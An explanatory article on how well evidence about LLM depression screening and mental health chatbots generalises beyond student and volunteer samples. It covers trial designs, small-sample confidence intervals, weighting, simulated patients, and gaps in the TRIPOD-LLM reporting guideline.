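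The researchers used 186 of the 189 interviews, 140 to build the model and 46 to test it. On those 46 people, the model's estimates were off by an average of 2.91 points on a scale from 0 to 24. The researchers then tested it on 86 people from what they call an independent dataset, where the average error was 2.86 points. When they replaced the 23 questions with irrelevant ones, about things like food and music, the errors rose to 5.12 and 5.45 points respectively, which shows that the answers to the original questions contained information about depression.

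The "independent" dataset is E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ. Its participants also talked to Ellie in English, followed the same procedure, and filled in the same questionnaire. The main difference is that a computer program, rather than a person, controlled Ellie. The participants were also somewhat older, with an average age of 46 compared with 38 in the training set, and fewer were women (22% compared with 44%).

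If the model had relied on quirks of the 140 training participants, or on how the human controllers ran the conversation, its error should have risen in this test. The model also worked on a sample that was older and mostly male, although 19 women are too few to measure its error in women precisely. In Sperrin and colleagues' terms, the test is good evidence for anyone who wants to use Ellie to interview similar people.

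The test can't show how the model would perform with patients in a clinic, speakers of another language or people who haven't just been asked about their symptoms. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the model works on social media posts, everyday conversations or online medical appointments. A reader who sees only "independent test dataset" in the abstract might assume that the people and setting changed much more than they did.

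The close agreement between 2.91 and 2.86 is also partly luck. Earlier researchers had used 56 of the 86 interviews, and on those the error was 3.07, which means it was about 2.5 on the other 30. When Lee's team had an LLM reword the prompt, the errors on the two test sets rose to 3.22 and 3.31, a larger change than switching datasets produced.

They also tried an LLM that had received extra medical training. Its error was lower than the original's on the first test set (2.59) but higher on the second (3.29). With samples this small, the reversal may be due to chance. Still, a team that had only the first test set would have chosen the medical version.

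## What do chatbot trials in student volunteers show about patients?

The main question about a chatbot that delivers care is how much better people get with it than they would have without it. Researchers usually answer this with a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to something else, such as a waiting list. If the trial is large and few people drop out, a difference between the groups at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

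Randomisation happens after people have joined the trial, so it can't correct for who joined. Suppose a chatbot lowers depression scores by three points more than a waiting list does in people with mild symptoms, but by only one point more in people with severe symptoms. The average benefit is then

*(share with mild symptoms × 3) + (share with severe symptoms × 1)*

If a chatbot improved scores by three points in people with mild symptoms and one point in people with severe symptoms, the average benefit in a trial of 200 students, 90% of them with mild symptoms, would be 2.8 points. In a clinic where only 25% of patients have mild symptoms, it would be 1.5 points. If the gains were reversed, the average would be 1.2 points in the trial and 2.5 in the clinic. Either pattern is plausible, because people with mild symptoms have less room to improve, but people with severe symptoms may find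 it hard to concentrate on the exercises.

The trial would probably not show the difference, because it would include only 20 severely depressed students, ten in each group. If their scores had a standard deviation of five points, the 95% interval for the benefit in those 20 would be almost nine points wide.

### Scripted chatbots

The early trials tested chatbots that mostly sent prewritten messages. Woebot, for example, takes users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 students through a flyer on social media. For two weeks, 34 used Woebot, while the other 36 had a link to a government ebook about depression in students. At the end, the Woebot group scored 11.1 on the PHQ-9, a depression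 questionnaire, compared with 13.7 for the ebook group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

The dropout rate was 9% in the Woebot group and 31% in the ebook group. The researchers estimated the missing scores from the rest of the data. The trial's estimate of Woebot's benefit is too high if the students who abandoned the ebook had mostly recovered and lost interest, and too low if they were doing badly.

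Fitzpatrick and colleagues call their participants "nonclinical", yet 46% had PHQ-9 scores in the range for moderately severe or severe depression. The recruitment flyer asked for students who thought they had symptoms. At least in severity, these students may have been closer to patients than the label suggests.

A year later, Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018), in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, tested another chatbot on 74 students from 15 American universities. Fifty used Tess for two or four weeks and 24 received the same ebook. Almost nobody dropped out. Anxiety improved in both Tess groups compared with the ebook group, but depression improved significantly only in the two-week group.

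The Tess trial is weaker independent support for the Woebot trial than it appears, because it tested a similar chatbot on the same sort of volunteer. Fulmer and colleagues explain in a *Correction* (2026) that they designed the Tess trial to mirror the earlier study. Nobody can check the conversations now, because the company that made Tess has closed and the transcripts no longer exist. A later pilot trial, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students*, found no significant difference in depression or anxiety after eight weeks between 39 students assigned to Tess and 34 controls.

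### Newer chatbots in students

Recent trials are much larger. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai users scored 2.15 points lower than the waiting list on a 21-point anxiety scale (95% interval 1.65 to 2.65) and 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 (1.35 to 2.63). Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the three groups.

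Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety by 2.17 points. But group therapy did no better than the waiting list, so this result adds little to the comparison between Kai and the waiting list. A clinic can't use it to judge whether Kai could replace a therapy that works.

The trial had enough participants to keep sampling error small, but its sample was narrow by design. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), limited it to students aged 18 to 35 with mild to moderate distress, who took part for course credit. It excluded anyone receiving psychotherapy or psychiatric medication, so most patients at a psychiatric clinic could not have joined. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.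 Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

A trial in people who are mostly well can also make a chatbot look ineffective. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app that uses OpenAI's language models, on 486 undergraduates at three American campuses. They also took part for course credit, and 66% completed all four surveys. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive mood and less loneliness than students on a waiting list, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

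Cachia's team, which includes two employees of the company that makes Flourish, attributes this partly to the nonclinical sample and partly to the app's focus on prevention. People who start with few symptoms have little room to improve. The Flourish and Kai results therefore don't show whether either would help depressed patients. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effects depended on students' initial mental health, but such a difference would be hard to detect in a mostly healthy sample.

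### Newer chatbots in adults with symptoms

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, in people with more serious symptoms. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

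In *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Dartmouth reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users of the chatbot Therabot with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in users at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages compare users with their earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Therabot's effect is the difference between its users' improvement and that of people on the waiting list, which is smaller than these percentages if the waiting list also improved.

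It is also unclear how closely these participants resembled patients. Dartmouth describes them as diagnosed or at high risk, whereas Psychiatric News (2025) describes them as adults who self-reported clinically significant symptoms. None were taking medication for their condition, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. The trial is better evidence about depressed adults than any trial of mildly distressed students, but people who answer an advertisement for a chatbot may be unusually willing to use one.

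Other trials in adults have had less encouraging results or addressed a different question. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, recruited 185 adults online and compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no treatment. They found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety and called for a larger sample. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared an AI therapy app with static workbooks in 540 adults with elevated symptoms. They mainly studied how much people used the material, which matters only if using it helps them get better.

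Trials inside health services are harder to run, as the small Wysa trial among London patients showed.

### Do the effects differ between samples?

Meta-analyses can compare trials in different kinds of people. They usually express each result as a standardised effect, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is five points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 2.5 points.

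Feng, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People*, reviewed 15 trials whose participants had average ages between 12 and 25. They called a sample clinical if its members had a formal diagnosis, subclinical if they had reported or screened positive for symptoms, and nonclinical otherwise. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) made a similar comparison for CBT chatbots. The table gives the effects on depression, with positive numbers favouring the chatbot.

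| Sample | Feng and colleagues | CBT chatbot review |
|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 0.04 (95% interval −0.38 to 0.46; two trials) | 0.47 (one trial) |
| Subclinical | 0.74 (0.50 to 0.98; six trials) | 0.23 |
| Clinical | 0.91 (−0.11 to 1.94; one trial) | 0.34 |

The two reviews disagree about which group benefits most. Feng's team found a significant difference between clinical and nonclinical samples, with almost no effect in the nonclinical ones, as one would expect if healthy people have little room to improve. The CBT review found no significant difference. Feng's clinical estimate comes from one trial and is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a very large benefit, so it doesn't show whether chatbots help young patients. Neither review found a significant effect on anxiety.

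Some evidence suggests that more complicated cases benefit as much as simpler ones. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) reviewed trials in adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. The effect on depression was 0.54 in samples with one kind of symptom and 0.57 in samples with both. These similar effects are reassuring about one difference between students and patients, but the comparison doesn't cover others, such as psychosis or depression that several treatments have failed to relieve.

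All these comparisons between patients and students have weaknesses because they are not randomised and the trials also differ in their chatbots, length and control groups. Standardising the effects can also make equal benefits look different. A two-point benefit is an effect of 0.50 in a student sample with a standard deviation of four, but 0.33 in a more varied group of patients with a standard deviation of six.

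Samples are also labeled inconsistently. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* includes the 70 students from the Woebot trial, who were described as "nonclinical" in the original paper. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a sample as clinical if researchers had recruited it in a healthcare setting, whether the illness was mental or physical. One trial they counted as clinical used ChatGPT to help explain knee surgery to patients with arthritis. Of the 19 comparisons in their meta-analysis, 14 were nonclinical and five clinical.

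The average effect in trials of generative chatbots was 0.30, with a 95% prediction interval of −0.85 to 1.67, so the next trial could show anything from substantial harm to a large benefit.

A better test would compare one chatbot with one alternative in a single trial that covers the whole range of severity and includes enough severely ill people to estimate the benefit for them separately.

### Harms that a trial can't show

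The Kai trial excluded students with active suicidal thoughts, a psychiatric crisis, psychosis or bipolar disorder. This is a reasonable precaution, since researchers should hesitate to leave a suicidal person with an unproven chatbot or on a waiting list, but it means the trial can't show how Kai responds to someone who is planning suicide, hearing voices or becoming manic. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, reports that the trial found no serious adverse effects, but the trial excluded the people most likely to suffer them.

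Bentley and colleagues (2026), who tested a safety benchmark for mental health chatbots, write that users commonly disclose acute symptoms to these chatbots. Developers have done little to prepare for this. In the review by Cho and colleagues, only three of 20 studies of counselling chatbots even briefly mentioned potential harms, and none systematically tested the chatbot's safety with high-risk users. University of Florida's *Ph.D. student investigates mental health AI chatbots tailored to college students* (2026) describes a review of nine chatbot studies in college students, which listed the lack of emergency procedures among the chatbots' limitations.

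Even without exclusions, most trials are too small to reveal a rare harm. If a chatbot caused a serious crisis in one user in 500, a trial with 34 users, like Woebot's, would have a 93% chance of recording no such crisis. With Therabot's 106 users the chance would be 81%, and with Kai's 336 it would still be 51%. Among 100,000 users, the same rate would produce about 200 crises. If a crisis did occur in a trial, the researchers would struggle to tell whether the chatbot had caused it.

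Short trials may also miss harms that take months to develop. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone et al., 2025) compared a generative version of Woebot with a scripted one in 160 American adults. The trial lasted two weeks, with no follow-up, and only 81 people used the generative version. A trial of that size and length is enough to catch frequent mistakes, but it can't rule out dependence on the chatbot or a slow worsening of delusions.

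Supervision during a trial can also hide what would happen without it. Clinicians monitored Therabot's messages and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team of clinicians, and a company that dropped the supervision could not cite it as evidence of safety. If a service with 100,000 users needed corrections at the trial's rate, its staff would have to make about 12,000 in four weeks.

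Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That may be a sensible choice for a mildly distressed student who is getting better, but a patient with severe depression who made the same choice could lose months of effective treatment.

### Students as the target population

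Students are convenient to study, but they are also a reasonable group to treat. In a large campus trial reported in WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health* (2026), nearly half of the 39,194 students who completed screening had, or were at high risk of, depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Rackoff, Zhang and Newman (2025) note in *Chatbot-delivered mental health support* that students tend to adopt new technology early. A university that wants a chatbot for its own mildly distressed students would learn more from the Kai trial than from a trial in middle-aged psychiatric patients.

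Student volunteers may still differ from the students a service has to reach. Rackoff's team surveyed 428 students at one American university in early 2024. About half had used a chatbot, but only 5% had sought mental health support from one in the past year. Among students with probable depression or generalised anxiety, the figure was 8%. These figures are probably too low now, since the survey took place little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Rackoff and colleagues also cite a chatbot trial in which only 3% of the distressed people invited had enrolled. If the other 97% would not use the chatbot, a large benefit among volunteers would mean only a small one for the campus.

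Researchers can deal with this by screening a whole student population and randomising the offer of help, so that students who ignore the offer still count in the results. The campus trial used this design, which would also suit a chatbot, to test a guided self-help programme based on CBT. According to UCLA (2026), whose researchers took part, the programme reduced symptoms, and far more students took it up than used the ordinary services to which the control group was referred.

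A student service also needs evidence about the students trials exclude. Cachia and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 American students in which 11% had considered suicide in the past year. Some of these students would use a campus chatbot, but the Kai trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts.

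## What can a reader work out from a table of participants?

With a paper's table of participants, a calculator and some population figures, a reader can often tell which parts of a claim have evidence behind them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the target population that the authors name or imply.
2. Compare each characteristic in the table with figures for that population.
3. List the groups with nobody in them, or almost nobody.
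4. Count the people with the condition in each group.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each group's result.
6. List the characteristics that the table leaves out.

### The invented study

Suppose we read in the invented study that its model "detects depression in adults and works equally well for men and women". The target population is then all adults, and we can take American adults as an example.

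In *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, Brody and Hughes (2025) report depression rates from a 2021–2023 national health survey. They count anyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed. Among people aged 12 and over, 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males met that threshold. The share fell with age, from 19.2% among people aged 12 to 19 to 8.7% among those 60 and over. It fell more steeply with income, from 22.1% in families below the poverty level to 7.4% in families with incomes at least four times the poverty level.

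If the invented study also used the PHQ-9, the share of its volunteers above the cut-off (20%) is normal for young people but more than twice the share among people over 60. Even if the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same in that older group, only 43% of its flags would be correct, compared with 67% among the students. Men make up 20% of the depressed volunteers, but they would make up about 39% of depressed people in the survey, assuming equal numbers of males and females. The study includes nobody over 24 or from outside the university, and it doesn't report incomes.

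The next steps are to count the depressed people in each group and calculate the intervals.

| Group | Above the cut-off | Detected | Exact 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16 | 12 (75%) | 48% to 93% |
| Men | 4 | 4 (100%) | 40% to 100% |
| Anyone over 24 | 0 | – | No estimate possible |

These intervals come from the exact probabilities of the binomial distribution, which is more cautious than the Wilson method in very small groups. *single event*, a statistics page hosted by the University of York, explains the calculation for a study in which nothing went wrong: find the true failure rate that would produce no failures with a probability of 0.025. If the model's true sensitivity in men is *s*, it detects four out of four with probability *s*⁴. Setting *s*⁴ = 0.025 gives *s* = 0.40. A model that misses most depressed men could therefore still produce this perfect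 result by luck. (The Wilson interval would start at 51%.)

A claim that a model "works equally well" should also cover people who are not depressed. Of the 80 volunteers below the cut-off, 18 were men. The model wrongly flagged eight of the 80, but the paper doesn't report their sex. The specificity in men could therefore be anywhere from 56%, if all eight were men, to 100%, if none were.

### "No significant difference"

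One possible defense is that a test found no difference between men and women. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.54 for four out of four against 12 out of 16, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

But the test was very unlikely to find a significant difference. If the model had detected only one of the four men, a sensitivity of 25% against 75% in women, the p-value would still have been 0.10. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a very large one. Here, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points worse in men to 49 points better.

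To support a claim of equality, researchers must decide how large a difference would matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If they would accept 10 points either way, and sensitivity is 80% in both sexes, they need about 123 depressed people of each sex. In the survey, 14.3% of men aged 20 to 39 were depressed, so researchers would have to screen about 860 men of that age to find 123. Yang and colleagues found a 13-point gap between female and male students, but even with 631 people above the cut-off, the interval was more than 15 points wide.

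A reader can also check what a significance test compared. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested models on the DAIC-WOZ interviews and reported the number of depressed people in each group, which makes the fourth step easy.

| Group | Interviewees | With depression | Effect of one person on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 85 | 23 | 4 points |
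| Men | 101 | 19 | 5 points |
| White | 78 | 21 | 5 points |
| African American | 51 | 9 | 11 points |
| Hispanic | 28 | 3 | 33 points |

The researchers ran GPT-4o-mini 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and compared the 20 results for women with the 20 for men. With one example, the average sensitivity was 81% for women and 74% for men (p = 0.07). With three, it was 71% for women and 73% for men (p = 0.56), and the researchers suggest that adding examples may reduce bias. However, the test treats the 40 results as independent, although every run used the same interviewees, so it only accounts for variation between runs. The evidence on whether the gap would appear in other people comes from just 23 women and 19 men, so a 95% interval for the gap extends at least 25 percentage points in each direction.

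The evidence for Hispanic interviewees is weaker still. A conventional model detected none of the three who were depressed. Junias and colleagues then retrained it with two methods meant to reduce differences between groups, and its average sensitivity for Hispanic interviewees rose to 88% with one and 100% with the other. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0% to 71% for none out of three and 29% to 100% for three out of three, so the intervals overlap widely.

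The version with 100% sensitivity also flagged nearly everyone. Its balanced accuracy implies a specificity of about 16% for Hispanic interviewees. It still scored 0.98 out of 1 on the paper's measure of fairness between Hispanic and White interviewees, because that measure compares only sensitivities and would give a perfect score to a model that flagged everyone in both groups.

### No failures so far

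Suppose the invented team recruits four more depressed men and the model detects all of them. It has now missed none out of eight. The largest true miss rate *m* that is reasonably compatible with this result solves

*(1 − m)⁸ = 0.05*

which gives *m* = 31%. This is a one-sided 95% bound: the miss rate can't be below zero, so the whole 5% goes to the upper end. The two-sided method used for the table above puts 2.5% there and gives 37%. Either way, the model might miss about a third of depressed men.

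For groups of more than 30, a well-known shortcut puts the highest plausible risk of a complication that has not occurred in *n* patients at 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. At 30 patients the shortcut gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%, but for eight people it gives 37.5% instead of 31%.

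A reader can also use the formula to work out how many cases in a row a model must detect to support a claim about its miss rate. To rule out a miss rate above 10% among depressed men, the model would have to detect 29 of them without missing one, and to rule out a rate above 5%, it would have to detect 59.

### Totals that hide combinations

Most tables give the number of men and the number of older people but not the number of older men. A sample of 100 people with 50 men and 50 people over 60 could contain anywhere from 0 to 50 men over 60. In general, if a sample of *N* people includes *M* men and *O* older people, the number of older men is at least *M* + *O* − *N* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *M* and *O*.

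*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares LLMs' answers, based on transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences, with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. The participants included 276 men and 40 people aged 65 or over, so the number of men aged 65 or over could be anywhere from 0 to 40. The paper reports accuracy by sex, by age and by race, but not for combinations of these. It also merges everyone who was not White into one group because the separate groups were small, so a reader can't tell whether a model did badly in one of them.

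Accuracy is easier to judge when the reader knows how many participants had the condition. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy for depression was 93% in the oldest group, or 37 of 40 people. Of all 555 participants, 81 (14.6%) had major depression. At the same rate, about six of the 40 would have had it. A program that always answered "no depression" would then be right for 34 of the 40, and GPT-4.1 Mini could have missed half of the depressed people in this group and still reached 93%. Over the whole sample, its accuracy was 86%, compared with 85% for always answering "no depression".

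The same problem affects the comparison between men and women. All five models were more accurate for men. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, was right for 91% of men and 82% of women. If a smaller share of the men than of the women were depressed, as in the national survey, a model that usually answers "no" would be right more often for men even if it were no better at detecting depression in them.

### A published table

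*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* has an unusually complete table. It covers 110 students recruited through a psychology department's participant pool and campus flyers. Each student had an interview about depression symptoms and another about their life history, and LLMs estimated the number of symptoms from the transcripts.

The researchers suggest that their approach could support clinical assessment, but they also call for larger and more diverse samples. A reader might therefore ask how well the students represent American adults who could be assessed for depression.

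Of the 110 participants, 75 were female and 35 male. Black students made up 26%, compared with 13.6% of the US population in the census figure that Rai and colleagues cite. Half the participants came from families with incomes of $100,000 or more, and only six came from families with less than $40,000. The national survey's income groups also depend on family size, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but poorer families are clearly scarce in the sample.

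**Missing groups.** Ages ran from 18 to 36, with a median of 20, but the standard deviation of 2.43 years shows that the sample was less varied than the range suggests. With that standard deviation, the squared distances from the mean add up to about 644. The 36-year-old accounts for about 250 of that, and anyone else aged 30 or over would add at least 97, so at most four others could have been that old. Guo and colleagues also tested HopeBot on a wide age range, 18 to 70, but only two of the 132 participants were over 64.

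Percentages can also make it hard to see how small a group is. In a sample of 110, 0.91% is one person, and the table has one transgender woman, one transgender man and one non-binary person. The 8.26% given for Hispanic students matches nine people out of 109 but no whole number out of 110, so one student probably didn't answer.

The table gives the students' number of symptoms, which averaged 1.83 and never exceeded eight out of ten, but not how many students were depressed. A second table gives PHQ-9 scores for 108 students, with an upper quartile of 8, so at most a quarter of them, or 27, can have reached the usual cut-off of 10. If 27 did, and they were spread across the groups in proportion, about nine would be men, seven would be Black and one or two would be Asian.

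The researchers don't give results by group, but a reader can work out how precise those results could have been. For the life-history interviews, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's estimates and the number of symptoms was 0.57. If it was also 0.57 among the 35 male students, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.76.

The table leaves out first language, physical illness and current treatment, all of which could affect how someone talks about their health. The interviewers asked about physical and mental health history, so the researchers probably have some of this information. Many studies provide much less than this table does. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* reviewed ten studies of depression screening, six of which did not directly describe the participants' ages.

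### Can weighting repair a sample?

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, or counting each person from an underrepresented group as more than one person and each person from an overrepresented group as less than one. To make the invented sample half male, each of the 22 men gets a weight of 50/22, or 2.27, and each of the 78 women gets 50/78, or 0.64.

This makes the results less precise, because they now depend heavily on a few people. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the loss:

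*effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)*

The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 78 × 0.41 + 22 × 5.17, or about 146. The effective sample size is 100²/146, or about 69, so the weighted sample is roughly as informative as 69 people chosen in the right proportions.

The loss is more obvious for sensitivity, which depends only on the 20 depressed volunteers. Their effective number falls to about 14. Weighting raises the sensitivity from 80% to 87% because the four men now count for almost half of it. If the model had missed one of those men, the weighted sensitivity would be 75%.

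Weighting also can't make the sample represent people over 24, because it contains none. When a group is almost absent, weighting can make the results depend heavily on a few people. At most five of the 110 students were aged 30 or over. If that sample were weighted so that this age group made up half of it, the effective sample size would be 19 or less, and half of every result would depend on those few students.

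Even when possible, weighting assumes that the participants in each group resemble the rest of that group in the target population. The 22 male volunteers, for example, would have to write like men who did not volunteer. If men who are willing to describe their feelings to researchers are easier to classify than other men, giving them more weight makes the estimate worse.

### Can simulated patients fill the gap?

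An LLM can generate as many simulated 70-year-old male patients as a researcher wants, and several of the studies described earlier used invented cases. Simulated patients can substitute for real participants only if they resemble the population they represent.

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested this with 28,800 simulations. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) answered questionnaires as people from 120 groups, each a combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompts asked for answers based on how likely each symptom was in the person's group. Each model answered 30 times for each group in each of two formats, a clinician's notes and a self-description. Keough compared the PHQ-8 scores with those of American adults surveyed from 2005 to 2018.

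The simulated patients were believable individually but badly wrong as a population. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or a loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated patients with elevated scores had at least one of the two. The table covers the 14,400 simulations of people who were not transgender, since the survey can't be used to identify transgender adults.

| PHQ-8 result | Simulated patients | American adults |
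|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 or more | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Score of 5 to 9 | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| Score of 20 or more (severe) | None | 0.6% |
| Average for Black people minus average for White people | −0.13 | +0.33 |
| Average for Hispanic people minus average for White people | −0.03 | +0.24 |

Average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check. The models also did not reproduce the small differences in severity between Black or Hispanic adults and White adults, so anyone using these patients to study racial differences would probably miss them. A test of a screening model on these patients would include no severe cases outside the transgender groups. When a model answered twice for the same patient, the severity category changed about a third of the time.

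Part of the excess may come from comparing the simulations with the general public. The prompts described a screening, and people who come for screening tend to score higher. When Keough compared the simulations with primary-care patients instead, roughly half of the excess remained. Depression has also become more common since 2018, but comparing the simulations with the 2021–2023 survey reduced the excess by only about one point.

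All four models were inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better. But the audit didn't vary age, so it gives no reason to trust simulated older patients, the people most often missing from student samples. The simulated patients also produced only questionnaire scores, while a clinical language model has to be tested on patients' words. If one LLM generates the speech of a depressed man of 70 and another classifies it as depressed, the match may only reflect similar assumptions in both models about how such men talk.

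### When the demographics match

A study's result may not generalize even if its sample has the right proportions in every row of the table and enough cases in each group.

Groups that look the same in a table of participants can still differ in ways that affect a model's performance. In the Facebook study by Rai and colleagues, Black and White users were matched on gender and age, so a table with only those two characteristics would show identical groups. Yet the model trained on White users did much worse on Black users.

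A longer table would have shown that these groups differed in race, but no table of participants could explain the gap between two results in the "Mirror" study. The same 110 students gave both interviews, yet GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with the number of symptoms at 0.90 when based on the depression interview and at 0.57 when based on the life history. Only the questions had changed, so a clinic whose patients matched those students perfectly would still need to know which questions it was going to ask.

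The choice of model also affects who screens positive, even with the same participants and interviews. Lin compared random pairs of LLM raters that each had an AUC of at least 0.70. On average, two raters gave different screening results for 40% of the participants. Adjusting the raters' scores using known questionnaire results from 40 participants raised accuracy from about 60% to 75% and halved the disagreement, to one participant in five.

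## What should a paper report so that its limits are visible?

Readers can check whether a sample supports a claim only if the authors describe the sample. Reporting guidelines list what authors should describe but don't set standards for the research itself, so a study with 20 depressed participants can follow a guideline fully and still be too small.

Gallifant and colleagues published TRIPOD-LLM in January 2025 for studies that develop or test LLMs in healthcare. It has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Nine subitems are most relevant to samples.

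| Item | What authors should report | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | The target population, the intended use and the intended users | Studies that test an LLM |
| 5b | How the data are distributed, with details such as source, language and country | All studies |
| 16a | The flow of people or texts through the study, with the numbers who have and don't have the condition | Tests that use patient data or health records |
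| 16b | Key characteristics, dates and sample size, for each data source and for development and test data | Tests that use patient data or health records |
| 16c | How important clinical variables compare between development and test data, if available | Tests with clinical outcomes |
| 16d | The number of participants and outcome events in each analysis | Tests that use patient data or health records |
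| 19b | Limitations, and their effects on bias, statistical uncertainty and generalisability | All studies |
| 19c | Known problems with the data, including representation and missing data | Studies that test an LLM |
| 19g | Next steps, with a view to applicability and generalisability | All studies |

### Could a study of students leave out the demographic table?

Items 16a, 16b and 16d begin "When using patient/EHR data" (an EHR is an electronic health record). Read literally, they don't apply to the invented study, which used writing samples from student volunteers. The paper could satisfy item 5b by stating that the study collected 100 texts in English at one American university and by giving the spread of questionnaire scores. It would still have to name a target population and discuss limitations, but it could do both without giving anyone's age or sex.

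The checklist mentions participants' demographic groups only in item 5d, which covers whether researchers cleaned and checked the data in the same way for each group. Item 7d calls for demographic information, but only about the assessors who make subjective judgements about outcomes. In a study like the one by Shin and colleagues, a team following the checklist literally would have to report the demographics of the psychiatrist who classified the diaries but not of the people who wrote them.

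Gallifant and colleagues probably didn't intend this loophole. They present the items as a minimum and stress fairness throughout, and an editor could reasonably treat anyone who fills in a depression questionnaire for a study as a source of patient data. But the loophole most affects studies of students, volunteers and social media users, which often have the narrowest samples. Replacing "patient" with "participant" would close it. Gallifant and colleagues planned to review the guideline every three months, and they direct users to its website for the current version.

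### What the other guidelines add

TRIPOD-LLM is an extension of TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in April 2024. On samples, the older guideline is stricter.

| | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' demographics | Required in all studies | "Key characteristics", for patient data or health records |
| Sample size | Authors must justify it | Authors must state it, for patient data or health records |
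| Confidence intervals | Required | Not mentioned |
| Results by group | Required for key groups | Not mentioned |
| Non-representative sample | Named as an example of a limitation | Covered by a general item on representation |
| Abstract | Must give the numbers of participants and outcome events, and confidence intervals | Must name the test data or population |

The last row matters because many readers read only the abstract. An abstract that reported "80% sensitivity in student volunteers" could meet TRIPOD-LLM's separate checklist for abstracts without revealing that only 20 of the students were depressed.

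Collins and colleagues wrote TRIPOD+AI mainly for models that don't generate text, though they note that many of its principles also apply to models that do. When an LLM returns a risk or a yes-or-no answer, its output is a prediction, so researchers testing it have little reason to skip either guideline.

*The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also asks for more than TRIPOD-LLM does. It asks researchers to report all available sociodemographic information about the people in both the training and test data, and to discuss any way the data don't represent the intended setting. It also asks them to choose prompts on separate data, and notes that earlier studies had set aside 5% of their data or at least 50 to 100 samples for this. If the invented team set aside 50 volunteers, it would have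 only about ten depressed students left for the test.

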